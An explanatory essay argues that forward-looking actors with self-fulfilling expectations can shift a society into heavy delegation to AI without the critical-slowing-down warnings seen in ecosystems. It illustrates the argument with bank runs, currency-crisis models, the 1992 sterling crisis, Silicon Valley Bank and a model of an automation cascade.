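# Forward-looking actors, self-fulfilling expectations and social transitions that give no slowing-down warning

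## The argument and the terms it uses

Some systems that can change abruptly, including lakes, fish stocks and parts of the climate, recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as the change approaches. Researchers call this critical slowing down and have based statistical warnings on it. A society sliding into dependence on AI might not give the same warning, according to an argument with roots in economics. Firms, investors, workers and governments choose partly by what they expect one another to do next. If enough of them revise their expectations together, a society can move from one way of working to another even though its recovery from small shocks had looked normal until then.

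The dependence in question is delegation to AI, in which people hand over tasks or decisions they used to handle themselves. It can be measured as a share of firms, tasks or decisions, and so tracked over time.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes the danger that a slowing-down warning would be meant to signal. It defines gradual disempowerment as a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and nation-states through small, steady advances in AI, with no abrupt takeover by machines. People control these systems explicitly, such as by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because an economy or a state that needs people in order to function tends to stay roughly in line with what they want. Both kinds of control can weaken as AI replaces human labour and thinking. CBS News' *The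 AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* brought the idea to a general audience in October 2026.

A loss that happens in small steps is hard to notice, so researchers want to know where the points of no return lie. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Kulveit and colleagues list finding these thresholds among their research priorities. It also suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting might reveal disempowerment before its worst effects. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) find a threshold in a mathematical model of people who delegate to AI, where human skill collapses abruptly once the AI passes a critical level of capability.

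Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave the social mechanisms of change unspecified, including whatever would turn a slow drift into a decisive break. In Jedlička's view, these accounts extrapolate current trends, include only feedback loops that make matters worse, and assume little organised public resistance. Jedlička expects branching paths instead, and treats anticipation as a cause of change, because a society that believes a technological threshold is close may change course sharply before anyone reaches it. Jedlička calls this "social singularity", and most of the examples concern backlash and conflict, though anticipation could also speed up AI. The argument about slowing down also treats expectations as causes, but it is narrower and concerns what the data would look like just before the break.

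### One curve with two folds

An equilibrium is a state that persists because nobody gains by acting differently, given what everyone else does. A single curve can show how equilibria disappear.

The equilibria can be drawn on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the fundamentals, which are the conditions that affect payoffs regardless of what anyone believes, such as how much AI can do for a given price. The vertical axis shows the share of tasks that people delegate. If delegation did not encourage more delegation, the equilibria would form a simple line rising from left to right. If it reinforces itself strongly enough, the line bends back into an S. The lower arm of the S represents little delegation and the upper arm a lot. The points between the arms are also equilibria, but they are unstable, so after a slight push the system moves further away instead of returning.

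Suppose that at today's level of capability the three equilibria are delegation shares of 15, 40 and 80 per cent. After a shock that lifts the share from 15 to 20 per cent, the share sinks back to 15, and the speed of that return is the recovery rate. If a shock instead carries the share past 40 per cent, the share keeps rising to 80.

As AI slowly improves, the lower arm and the unstable stretch of the S move closer together until they meet and vanish at the right-hand bend. This meeting point is called a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. Past it, only the upper arm remains, so delegation rises to that arm even if the last improvement was tiny. Undoing that improvement would not restore the old state, because the upper arm persists until conditions move back to the left-hand bend.

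Why should recovery slow down on the approach to a fold? Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a review that drew together work on ecosystems, climate, medicine and finance, give a small example. Take a quantity x that changes according to

dx/dt = c(x − s)(x − u),

where s is the stable equilibrium, u is an unstable one above it, and c is a positive constant. Move x a little way from s, by a distance d. To a close approximation the distance then changes at the rate −c(u − s)d, so it shrinks exponentially, with a recovery rate of c(u − s). That is the gap between the two equilibria multiplied by a constant. Halve the gap and recovery takes twice as long. Close it and a small displacement no longer fades at all. (In this stripped-down equation the two equilibria exchange stability when they meet, whereas at a fold they disappear, but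 the recovery rate goes to zero in both cases.)

Every continuous model shows this slowdown as it approaches a fold. In the models that Scheffer and colleagues discuss, the slowdown also tends to begin far from the fold and proceed smoothly, which is why it appealed to people looking for a warning.

### From slow recovery to a statistic

The direct test would be to disturb the system slightly and time its return, which nobody can do to an economy every month. But real systems receive small shocks all the time, so the pattern of their ordinary fluctuations also shows how quickly they recover.

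Let y(n) be the distance of a series from its equilibrium at observation n, and let Δt be the time between observations. Between shocks the distance decays exponentially at a rate λ. For a stable equilibrium λ is negative, and its size is the recovery rate. Over one interval a deviation therefore shrinks by the factor a = exp(λΔt), after which a new random shock arrives:

y(n+1) = a·y(n) + σε(n).

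Here ε(n) is a random draw from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the typical size of the shocks. The factor a is the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between the series and its value one period earlier. It is small when recovery is fast and approaches one as recovery slows, so last month's deviation is a better predictor of this month's when recovery is slow.

The variance takes one more step. If conditions hold still, the deviations have the same variance V in every period, and each new shock is independent of the deviation already there. So V = a²V + σ², which gives

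V = σ²/(1 − a²).

As λ approaches zero, a approaches one, the denominator approaches zero and the variance grows without limit. Two values of a give an idea of the scale:

| | a = 0.5 | a = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate per period | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Time for half of a shock to fade | 1 period | 13.5 periods |
| Part of a shock left after five periods | 3% | 77% |
| Variance of the deviations | 1.33σ² | 10.26σ² |

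The shocks are equally large in both columns, but the variance is nearly eight times as high in the second because the effects of old shocks last longer and accumulate.

Scheffer and colleagues show the same effect in a simulated animal population under harvesting. At a low maximum harvest rate, the correlation between successive states was 0.76 and the standard deviation was 0.016. At a rate 2.6 times as high, which put the population closer to collapse, the correlation was 0.90 and the standard deviation was 0.091.

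To look for slowing down in real data, an analyst removes the slow trend from a series, computes the main early-warning statistics, autocorrelation and variance, in a moving window, and checks whether both rise. A rise in autocorrelation matters more than its level, because measurement error lowers the level. Controlled experiments with lasers and neurons have confirmed that slowing down occurs, and one analysis that Scheffer and colleagues review found rising autocorrelation before all eight abrupt climate shifts it examined. Researchers have since applied the method to societies too, and Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) survey the results in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*.

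### Actors who look ahead

A lake has no expectations about next summer. People do, and two terms from economics describe the difference this makes.

The first is strategic complementarity, a situation in which an action becomes more worthwhile as more people take it. A messaging app, for example, is useless to its only user but nearly indispensable once all their friends use it. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, define the term by its effect on choices, so that complementarity exists when an increase in one player's action raises the best action for another.

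A forward-looking actor chooses now based on what they expect others to do later. For example, a commuter might leave work at three on the day before a public holiday because she expects everyone else to be on the road at five. A colleague who leaves at five because the road was clear last week has adaptive expectations, the economists' term for forecasts made by extrapolating or averaging the past.

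Complementarity can produce several equilibria, but it does not always. Cooper and John draw each actor's best choice as a curve that depends on what everyone else chooses. An equilibrium lies wherever the best choice equals the choice of the others. There can be more than one equilibrium only if, somewhere on the curve, an actor responds at least one-for-one to a change in the others' choices. If firms respond to a ten-point rise in their rivals' delegation by raising their own by four points, whatever the starting level, they influence each other but have only one equilibrium. If they raise it by twelve points over some range, there may be two stable equilibria with an unstable one between them, as on the S-shaped curve.

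### The four premises

The argument against relying on slowing down runs as follows.

1. What an actor gains by delegating to AI depends on how much others will delegate.
2. Actors anticipate this and move early, before the others have moved.
3. More than one equilibrium exists over a wide range of fundamentals.
4. Early-warning statistics register only how the system recovers near its present equilibrium.

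Therefore a quiet indicator does not show that a society is safe from a sudden shift.

In an invented example, insurance companies are deciding how many of their claims to hand to AI systems. The share is now about 15 per cent. Handing over more would be more profitable if the rest of the industry did the same, because repair shops and hospitals would then submit their documents in formats made for machines. Experienced claims handlers would also become scarce, since hardly any company would still be training them. An insurer that expects all this within two years signs the software contract and stops hiring trainees now.

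Whether that is wise depends on the other insurers. Each insurer does best to stay at 15 per cent if it expects the rest to stay there, and to go to 80 if it expects them to go to 80. Both levels are therefore equilibria, even though the AI systems are equally capable and cost the same in each case. An expectation-driven switch is a move from one of these equilibria to the other, caused by a change in what actors expect of each other while the first equilibrium still exists. A speech by the head of the largest insurer might set it off if every company takes the speech as a sign of what its rivals are about to do. Bank runs work the same way, since depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail.

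In the months before the speech, an analyst would have seen the share of delegated claims fluctuate around 15 per cent, with half of each small deviation gone a month later. The autocorrelation stayed at 0.5 and the variance was flat. Both readings were correct, because the low equilibrium was as stable as before, the unstable point was still at 40 per cent, and λ had not changed. The industry left 15 per cent because the companies came to expect a different future, and no measurement of how quickly small deviations faded could have detected that.

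This differs from a tipping point in the usual sense. Dakos and colleagues describe tipping as an abrupt change in response to a gradual change in conditions, and the statistics have nothing to detect without that gradual change. In the insurance case, the shift can happen without any change in conditions. The theory of early warnings already allows for failures of this general kind. Scheffer and colleagues count a shift as a false negative if a rare extreme event drove the system to another state while its distance from the bifurcation stayed the same.

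The conclusion is only that "no sudden shift is near" does not follow from "no fold is near". Rising autocorrelation and variance are still a reason to suspect that a fold is near, and steady values are still some evidence that none is. The conclusion depends on all four premises. If insurers gained nothing from each other's choices, a speech about the industry's future would give none of them a reason to move. If they reacted only to past figures, none would follow until the share had begun to creep away from 15 per cent. If there were only one equilibrium, their expectations would have no second state to settle on. And if the statistics could reflect beliefs as well as recoveries, the months before the speech might not have looked quiet.

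## Bank runs and currency attacks as self-fulfilling events

The insurers were hypothetical, but real banks and currencies have collapsed in much the way the argument describes. Economists have studied these collapses for more than forty years and still disagree about how many were caused by expectations and how many would have happened later anyway.

### A bank with two equilibria

A bank lets people withdraw their deposits at any time but lends the money out for years. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) describes this as a mismatch, because the bank can't sell its loans quickly at a high price, yet its depositors can all ask for cash on the same morning. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) models this problem.

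Suppose 100 people each deposit 1 unit of money in a bank that promises to return 1 to anyone who asks. Each unit the bank invests will be worth 1.5 at maturity but only 0.8 if sold early. If 20 depositors need their money early, the bank sells 25 units to pay them, because 25 × 0.8 = 20. The other 75 grow to 112.5, so the remaining 80 depositors get about 1.41 each. That is more than the 1 they could withdraw now, so a depositor who expects only those 20 to withdraw will wait.

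If she expects everyone to withdraw, she also expects the bank to run out of money. The bank can raise only 80 today by selling all its assets, so it can pay only the first 80 people in the queue. She will get nothing if she waits but has an 80 per cent chance of getting 1 if she joins the queue, so she withdraws, as does everyone else who reasons the same way.

When w depositors withdraw and the bank can still pay them all, each person who waits receives

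1.5 × (100 − 1.25w) / (100 − w).

This equals 1 when w is about 57. A depositor is better off waiting if they expect fewer withdrawals than that, and running if they expect more. This threshold share corresponds to the unstable point at 40 per cent in the insurance example.

The bank's assets are equally good in both outcomes. In the original model, an early sale returns exactly what the bank invested, and the bank promises slightly more than that. Both versions are vulnerable to runs because the bank's promises add up to more than its assets would fetch today. A bank that promised only 0.8 to early withdrawers would be safe from runs, but it would be pointless because people could do as well by holding the assets themselves.

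Diamond and Dybvig consider two ways of removing the bad equilibrium. The bank can announce that it will stop paying after 20 withdrawals, so patient depositors know the other 75 units are safe whatever others do. This works badly if nobody knows how many people will need cash, because if 30 do, ten of them get none. A government guarantee of deposits avoids that problem. If normal withdrawals are predictable, the guarantee costs nothing, because depositors who trust it have no reason to run.

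Without such protection, almost any event that everybody sees could start a run. Diamond and Dybvig mention a bad earnings report, a run on another bank, a gloomy government forecast and sunspots. *Do Sunspots Matter?* (Cass and Shell, 1983) made "sunspot" the standard term for a random event that has no effect on anyone's tastes, resources or technology but still changes what happens, because people believe it will. If the depositors in a town believed that banks fail after a red moon, a sceptic among them would have to run too when one appeared, because the others would. People would still open accounts as long as red moons were rare, since the bank would serve them better than the alternatives on every other night.

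### Currencies that must fall and currencies that might

A government that fixes its exchange rate promises to trade its own currency for foreign money at a set price, and keeps reserves of foreign money to do so. Speculators who doubt the promise sell the currency, hoping to buy it back more cheaply after the government abandons the fixed rate.

The earliest models of such attacks, which economists call first-generation models, explain them without a change of mood. In *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, Krugman (1996) restates his 1979 model. Suppose people want to hold 100 units of a currency while they trust the fixed rate, but only 80 once they expect it to lose value steadily. The central bank has issued 40 of the 100 by lending to the government, and reserves back the other 60. Each year the government covers its deficit by borrowing 5 more from the central bank. The public does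 not want the extra money and exchanges it for reserves, so reserves fall by 5 a year and would run out after 12 years.

The attack comes after eight years, when the central bank has 20 units of reserves left. If speculators waited until the reserves had gone, people would suddenly want to hold 20 units less of the currency, and the bank would have no reserves to buy them with. The currency's value would drop overnight, and anyone who had sold the day before would have made a certain profit. So everyone wants to sell the day before, and by the same reasoning the day before that. The attack doesn't come before reserves fall to 20, because a central bank with more than that can buy everything the speculators sell and keep the rate fixed.

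Danielsson (2013), in *Currency Crisis Models*, derives the date in a version that uses logarithms:

T = (log ē − d₀)/μ − α.

Here ē is the fixed exchange rate, d₀ is the log of the central bank's initial lending, μ is the rate at which that lending grows, and α measures how strongly people cut their holdings of money when interest rates rise. The fraction is the date at which the reserves would have run out without an attack, so the attack comes α periods before that. In the numerical example, a third of the original reserves disappear in a day, although everybody could have worked out the date years before, so a sudden crisis need not be self-fulfilling.

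Second-generation models drop the assumption of a steady decline. *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* (Obstfeld, 1986) showed that a fixed exchange rate can collapse even if it could have lasted indefinitely. The 1996 published version of *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (Obstfeld, 1995) contains a game simple enough to check by hand. Two traders each hold 6 units of the currency, and selling costs a trader 1 unit. If their combined sales exhaust the government's reserves, the currency falls, and each trader gains half a unit for every unit of reserves they bought.

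| Government's reserves | Result if one trader sells | Result if both sell | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The seller loses 1 | Each loses 1 | Both hold |
| 10 | The seller loses 1 | Each gains 1.5 | Both hold, or both sell |
| 6 | The seller gains 2 | Each gains 0.5 | Both sell |

Reserves are the fundamentals here, and they determine the outcome when they are 20 or 6. When they are 10, an attack is possible but not certain, because each trader's best move depends on what she expects the other to do.

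Krugman doubted that countries spend much time in that middle position. Governments rarely run out of reserves; they give up when defending the currency does too much harm. Let g be the gap between the fixed rate and the rate the government would choose if it had made no promise, and let C be the harm to the government from breaking that promise. In Krugman's formula, the harm from keeping the fixed rate is (ag)² if markets trust it and ((a + b)g)² if they expect it to go, because interest rates then rise. The government gives up the rate when this harm exceeds C. With a = b = 1 and C = 9, the fixed rate survives any attack while g is below 1.5 and collapses even without an attack once g passes 3. Between those values, the outcome depends on what markets expect.

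But if everyone knows that g will grow and eventually pass 3, the day-before reasoning applies again and the attack comes as soon as g reaches 1.5. If g gets worse only with probability p in each period, the uncertain range runs from 1.5 to 3/(1 + p). At p = 0.5 the range ends at 2 instead of 3, so it is two thirds shorter. Large speculators shrink it further, since a speculator famous for breaking currencies can start an attack just by selling.

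This weakens the third premise of the argument about slowing down, which needs more than one equilibrium over a wide range of conditions. Insurers who all expect AI to keep improving are closer to Krugman's country, with its predictably widening gap, than to a bank whose assets never change. The range in which they could either stay at 15 per cent or leave may be narrower than the S-shaped curve suggests. But the same reasoning implies that they would leave early, well before the fold. How early depends on how quickly they can move, and a company with staff and contracts moves more slowly than a currency trader.

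### Small errors that leave one threshold

A more general objection is to these models' assumption that every depositor or trader sees the fundamentals exactly, knows that the others do too, knows that they know it, and so on. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, showed that in two-player games, a small private error in what each player sees can leave a single equilibrium. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, applied the idea to many speculators.

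Let θ stand for the strength of a currency, and suppose an attack succeeds if the share of traders who attack exceeds θ. Each attacker pays a cost c and receives 1 if the attack succeeds. The currency falls regardless of what traders do if θ is below 0, and survives regardless if θ is 1 or more. For values from 0 up to 1, either outcome would be possible if all the traders knew θ exactly.

Now each trader has a private reading of θ with a small error, and c is 0.3. A trader whose reading is exactly 0 thinks it as likely as not that θ is below 0. Her chance of success is therefore at least 0.5, which is worth a cost of 0.3, so she attacks. A trader with a slightly higher reading can work this out and expects people with lower readings to attack, which makes attacking worthwhile for him too. The same reasoning then applies to the next higher reading, and so on. Traders with readings well above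 1 hold back for the opposite reason, which leads traders with slightly lower readings to hold back as well, and so on downwards.

Somewhere the two meet, at a trader who is indifferent. She has no idea how her reading ranks among the others, so in her eyes the share of people with lower readings, who will attack, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Let θ* be the strength at which the currency only just falls. At that strength the share attacking is exactly θ*, and the attack succeeds whenever the share is larger. She puts the chance of that at 1 − θ*. Being indifferent means that this chance equals the cost:

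1 − θ* = c, so θ* = 1 − c.

With c = 0.3 the currency falls whenever its strength is below 0.7 and survives whenever it is above. Raise the cost of attacking to 0.6 and the threshold drops to 0.4. (Morris and Shin's own formula for very small errors gave the indifferent trader even odds of success. Heinemann corrected it in a comment in 2000: the odds depend on how large an attack has to be, as they do here.)

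Morris and Shin explain why a tiny error matters so much by what people know about each other's knowledge. Suppose readings can be wrong by at most 0.01, and everyone's reading is 0.10 above the level at which the currency would fall by itself. Everyone then knows that the currency is sound, which is the first step. The second step, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, requires readings at least 0.03 above that level, and each further step adds 0.02. Readings of 0.10 are therefore too low for the sixth step, which requires 0.11. However high the readings are, some later step fails, and a doubt several steps removed from the facts can be enough to start an attack.

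Traders in this model still attack because they expect others to, but their expectations now follow from the fundamentals. In *Expectations and information in second generation currency crises models*, Sbracia and Zaghini find that greater uncertainty can produce a single equilibrium in which speculators attack, even if their average expectation stays the same.

There is a single threshold only when private information is precise enough relative to public information. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, give the exact condition for a model with normally distributed errors. If s is the standard deviation of the errors in private information and z is the standard deviation of the error in public information, there is one equilibrium when s/z² is at most √(2π), about 2.5, and there can be several when it is higher. With s = 0.1 and z = 0.3, the ratio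 is 1.1, so there is one equilibrium. If z is halved to 0.15, making the public information twice as accurate, the ratio rises to 4.4 and there can be several. Better public information can therefore make self-fulfilling crises possible again, because everyone relies more on the same news and can coordinate on it.

Angeletos and colleagues show that several equilibria can also appear when a currency can be attacked repeatedly, even where a single round would have had only one. If the currency survives an attack, it becomes public knowledge that it is not among the weakest. Periods when no attack is possible can then alternate with periods when a large attack is possible, without any change in the fundamentals. In their model, the fundamentals may predict whether a currency eventually falls, but not when or after how many attacks.

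If there are several equilibria, reserves and bank accounts show who is vulnerable but not when a run or attack will happen. If there is a single threshold, the distance to it is a real warning and worth measuring, but withdrawals need not recover more slowly as the threshold approaches. For example, with c = 0.3 and errors of at most 0.01 in observing the strength θ, nobody attacks at θ = 0.72 and everybody attacks at θ = 0.69. With exact knowledge, the quiet equilibrium would have lasted until θ fell below 0, so the attack comes while θ is still far above the point where that equilibrium disappears. The argument's conclusion can therefore hold even if its third premise fails, though the case for watching fundamentals is then much stronger.

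### Sterling in 1992

The European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM) held member currencies within narrow bands, in practice against the German mark. After reunification in 1990, Germany borrowed heavily to fund the former East Germany, and its central bank raised interest rates to keep inflation down. The other members had to keep their rates high too, even those in recession. On the morning of 16 September 1992, the Bank of England raised its rate from 10 to 12 per cent and announced a further rise to 15, which never took effect. Sterling left the ERM that evening, and the Italian lira followed. Danielsson puts Britain's loss at £3.3 billion.

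Morris and Shin cite work suggesting that speculators could have broken the ERM at any time in the previous two years or more, which makes beliefs look important here. Governments that abandoned their fixed rates also did not then loosen policy in the way the speculators might have been predicting.

Krugman instead points to worsening economic and political conditions. In the five countries he examines (France, Italy, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom), output had fallen well below its normal level, and each government had a growing reason to want lower interest rates. Danish voters had also rejected the Maastricht treaty on European union in June, which showed that public support for a common currency was weaker than investors had thought. Krugman adds that people often mistakenly conclude that the crisis was self-fulfilling because Britain would have stayed in the ERM without the attack.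 The same is true of a country whose reserves are running out predictably. To show that a crisis was self-fulfilling, one has to show that an earlier attack would also have worked.

Sweden shows how hard it is to tell beforehand whether a currency attack will succeed. It pegged the krona to the ERM currencies without belonging to the ERM. When speculators attacked in September, the central bank raised its overnight rate to 500 per cent and the attack failed. They attacked again two months later, and Sweden let the krona float. Someone looking only at November might conclude that an attack could have succeeded at any time that autumn. Nobody knew how much pain a government would accept to defend its currency until speculators tested it, so the claim that sterling was vulnerable for two years relies partly on hindsight.

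Danielsson notes that the countries with the weakest fundamentals were the first to be attacked and the first to leave, which supports Krugman's view. The evidence from timing is less clear, because interest rates stayed calm until that summer, which is hard for either side to explain. Krugman also concedes that there is no direct test of whether a given crisis had to happen.

### Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

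Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors in California, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. By the end of that year the bank had losses of about $15 billion on bonds it meant to keep until they matured, nearly as much as its equity of about $16 billion. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, so most of its customers, like the depositors in Diamond and Dybvig's model, could lose money if others withdrew first.

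On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold about $21 billion of bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday, according to the order California's regulator issued to close the bank on Friday. The Federal Reserve reported in its April review that the bank had expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion that Friday. Together, the two amounts came to about 85 per cent of its deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, lost $16.7 billion in deposits over ten days in September 2008, according to its regulator.

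California described the bank in its order as financially sound before 9 March, while the Federal Reserve blamed years of bad management. The bonds were easy to sell and had really lost value, which fits an older theory, which Diamond and Dybvig trace to Irving Fisher in 1911, that depositors leave because the bank's assets no longer cover what it owes them. But the bank's solvency also depended partly on whether depositors believed it was solvent. The losses mattered far less while they stayed and accepted low interest, because the bank could then hold the bonds until they paid out in full.

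Weak fundamentals explain why customers fled this bank rather than a stronger one, but not why they fled on that particular day, because its published accounts had shown losses of that size since the autumn. Wednesday's announcement contained some bad news, but it also gave thousands of closely connected customers the same reason to wonder what the others would do. Deposits fell from $189 billion to $173 billion over 2022. About a quarter of them then left in a single day, so even a perfect daily record would have contained only one observation of the run before the bank closed.

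## Why forward-looking adjustment can skip slowing down

Bank customers can move their money in an afternoon, but an industry would need years to replace staff with AI, because firms have to rewrite contracts, rebuild their systems and let people go. Several economic models explain why even a change this slow need not be preceded by slower recovery from shocks, and one of them also shows when it would be.

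### One equation, two kinds of forecast

An invented example with a single equation isolates the effect of looking ahead. Let p be the distance of an industry's delegated share from its usual level, and suppose it depends partly on what firms expect it to be next month:

p(t) = a × [forecast of p(t+1)] + s(t).

The number a measures how strongly the forecast affects what firms do now. The term s stands for outside shocks, such as a change in the price of AI, and half of each shock remains a month later.

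If firms extrapolate, they expect next month's figure to equal the latest one they have seen, which is last month's. The equation becomes

p(t) = a·p(t−1) + s(t).

This is the earlier equation for recovery from small shocks, except that the shocks now persist. The lag-1 autocorrelation is (a + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5a), which approaches one as a approaches one.

If firms look ahead, they forecast p from what they know about the shocks. Suppose p is always some multiple k of the current shock. Half of that shock will remain next month, so the best forecast is 0.5k·s(t). Putting this into the equation gives k = 0.5ak + 1, and therefore

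p(t) = s(t)/(1 − 0.5a).

Here the delegated share moves in step with the shocks, so it has the same autocorrelation as the shocks, 0.5, whatever the value of a.

| | a = 0.5 | a = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation, firms extrapolate | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Autocorrelation, firms look ahead | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Variance, firms extrapolate | 2.2 × variance of s | 28.8 × variance of s |
| Variance, firms look ahead | 1.8 × variance of s | 3.6 × variance of s |

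The variance still doubles when firms look ahead, because each shock has a larger effect. But shocks that were 43 per cent larger would also double it, and an analyst who sees only p could not tell whether the shocks had grown or their effect had.

Both versions behave differently once a reaches one. In the extrapolating version, deviations stop fading. In the forward-looking version, today's value depends on all expected future shocks, weighted by powers of a, and Whelan (2025), in *Models with Rational Expectations*, notes that whether to solve such an equation forwards or backwards depends on the size of a. Lubik and Schorfheide (2003), in *Testing for Indeterminacy*, study the same equation with shocks that do not persist. When a is below one, the equation has one stable solution, and the data look the same for every such value of a. When a is above one, there are many stable solutions,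 so sunspots can affect the outcome and the series can become autocorrelated. At a = 1.25, a wave of optimism that loses a fifth of its strength each month is self-fulfilling, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. This autocorrelation appears only once self-fulfilling moves are already possible, which is too late for a warning.

Lubik and Schorfheide looked for this pattern in American data on output, inflation and interest rates. They concluded that monetary policy allowed self-fulfilling expectations before 1979 but not after 1982. They warned that any source of sluggishness missing from their model would bias the result towards finding self-fulfilling expectations.

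In some respects, real forecasters resemble the extrapolating firms more than the forward-looking ones. Cai (2025), in *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle*, finds that after a shock, professional forecasters expect income to stay close to its current level, which makes consumer spending respond slowly. In *Behavioral learning equilibria*, people who use a simple rule to forecast from the average and autocorrelation of past data make asset prices highly persistent. The flat 0.50 in the table is therefore a limiting case.

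### History and expectations

The delegated share in this equation can jump instantly, unlike payrolls. *History vs. Expectations* (Krugman 1989, published in 1991) examines what happens when people adjust slowly.

In Krugman's model, workers choose between two industries. One always pays a wage of 1. The other pays less than 1 if hardly anyone works there and more than 1 if everyone does, because its workers become more productive as their number grows. Either industry could end up employing the whole workforce. Economists had usually assumed that workers gradually move to whichever industry pays more today. In that case, the outcome depends on how many workers start in each industry, which Krugman calls "history".

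He objects that if workers move slowly, moving must be costly. A worker who pays to move will care about wages for years to come, and those depend on where other workers go. So the slow adjustment that was supposed to let history determine the outcome also gives workers a reason to look ahead.

Let L be the share of workers in the industry with the variable wage, and L* the share at which the two wages are equal. Let q be the value of having a worker there rather than in the other industry, counting all future earnings. Then

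dL/dt = γq,

dq/dt = rq − β(L − L*),

where γ is the speed at which workers move, β is the strength with which their numbers raise the wage, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. Krugman shows that there is a range of starting points from which the economy can reach either end, and calls it the overlap. It exists only if

r² < 4βγ.

History determines the outcome in three cases. If r is high, workers are impatient and care little about what others will do later. If β is low, other people's choices hardly affect them. If γ is low, wages will stay near today's level for a long time whatever anyone expects.

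With β = 1, r = 0.1 and L* = 0.5, the overlap appears once γ exceeds 0.0025. At γ = 0.01, solving the equations gives an overlap that runs from 35 to 65 per cent of the workforce. When γ is high enough, the overlap covers every starting point.

Krugman also describes a path on which employment stays constant and then begins to rise at a random moment, so even a complete record of employment before that moment would be flat. People in the lower-paid industry stay there until then because they expect everyone else to start joining them at some unknown date. Krugman finds most such stories rather silly, but the model allows them.

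Matsuyama (1991), in *Increasing Returns, Industrialization, and Indeterminacy of Equilibrium*, reached a similar conclusion about poor countries. Self-fulfilling optimism can often start industrialisation where history alone would not, although some economies are in a trap they cannot escape through optimism.

### An automation cascade

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, apply this reasoning to generative AI. They model a local economy of service firms that all use AI. Human-augmented firms combine AI with a full team. They have to pay their staff even when business is slow, but they earn more from each extra customer because people check and tailor the work. Automated firms replace part of the team with AI and pay for it by usage, so their costs fall when they have fewer customers.

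Workers spend part of their wages at other local firms. Each payroll therefore supports demand across the economy, although the firm that pays it gets almost none of that demand back. Let x be the share of firms that keep their full teams, so that 1 − x is the delegated share. A firm's gain from keeping its team is

G(x) = κM(x) − dK.

Here M is the demand each firm faces, κ is the extra profit a full team earns per unit of demand, K is the full payroll, and d is the fraction of the team that AI could replace. This version holds wages fixed.

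In the paper's central case with highly autonomous AI, κ is 0.15 and d is 0.375. Suppose the payroll is 100. If every firm keeps its team, demand is 261, and the team earns an extra 0.15 × 261 = 39.2. That is more than the 37.5 the firm would save by automating. If every firm automates, lower total wages reduce demand to 238. A full team would then earn an extra 35.7, which is less than the 37.5 saved by automating.

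Both states are equilibria. The tipping share x*, at which a firm is indifferent, is 0.519. (In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), by Falk and Tsoukalas, automation pays whatever others do, so no change of expectations is needed.)

Firms can reorganise only when an opportunity arrives, which happens at random at a rate ρ. With ρ = 0.5 a year, a firm waits two years on average. If firms consider only current profits, each one keeps or rebuilds its team when x is above 0.519 and automates when x is below it. An economy that starts with 90 per cent of firms human-augmented therefore goes to 100 per cent.

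The same economy can collapse if firms look ahead. Suppose a firm gets its chance when x is 0.90 and expects all others to automate at their next opportunity. The share will then fall as 0.90·exp(−ρt). The firm has to live with its choice until its own next opportunity, so it compares x* with the average share it expects to face over that time, giving less weight to later dates. With a discount rate r, this average is

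x(r + ρ)/(r + 2ρ).

At r = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5 it equals 0.524x, or 0.47 when x is 0.90. That is below 0.519, so the firm automates even though a full team is still more profitable today. Every other firm reasons the same way, so the expectation comes true.

If switching costs nothing, an automation cascade can therefore be self-fulfilling from any share up to

x*(r + 2ρ)/(r + ρ),

which is 0.99 with these numbers. By the same reasoning in reverse, a recovery can be self-fulfilling from any share above 0.08. Between 8 and 99 per cent, the economy can go either way with the same AI and the same workforce.

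Better AI raises the profits of automated firms, which lowers κ and raises x*. The cascade can start from a state in which every firm has a full team once x* reaches 0.524, but that state remains an equilibrium until x* reaches 1.

Now suppose a small shock pushes x from 1 to 0.95 and firms still expect one another to keep their teams. Firms that dropped theirs rebuild them when they get the chance, so

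dx/dt = ρ(1 − x).

The gap halves every 1.4 years. The tipping share does not appear in the equation, so the recovery rate is the same however close x* is to 1.

| Tipping share x* | 0.30 | 0.519 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate near x = 1, per year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Autocorrelation of yearly observations | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Highest x from which a cascade can start | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |

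In the small equation from Scheffer and colleagues, the recovery rate was proportional to the gap between the stable and unstable equilibria. Here the gap shrinks from 0.70 to 0.10, but the recovery rate does not change.

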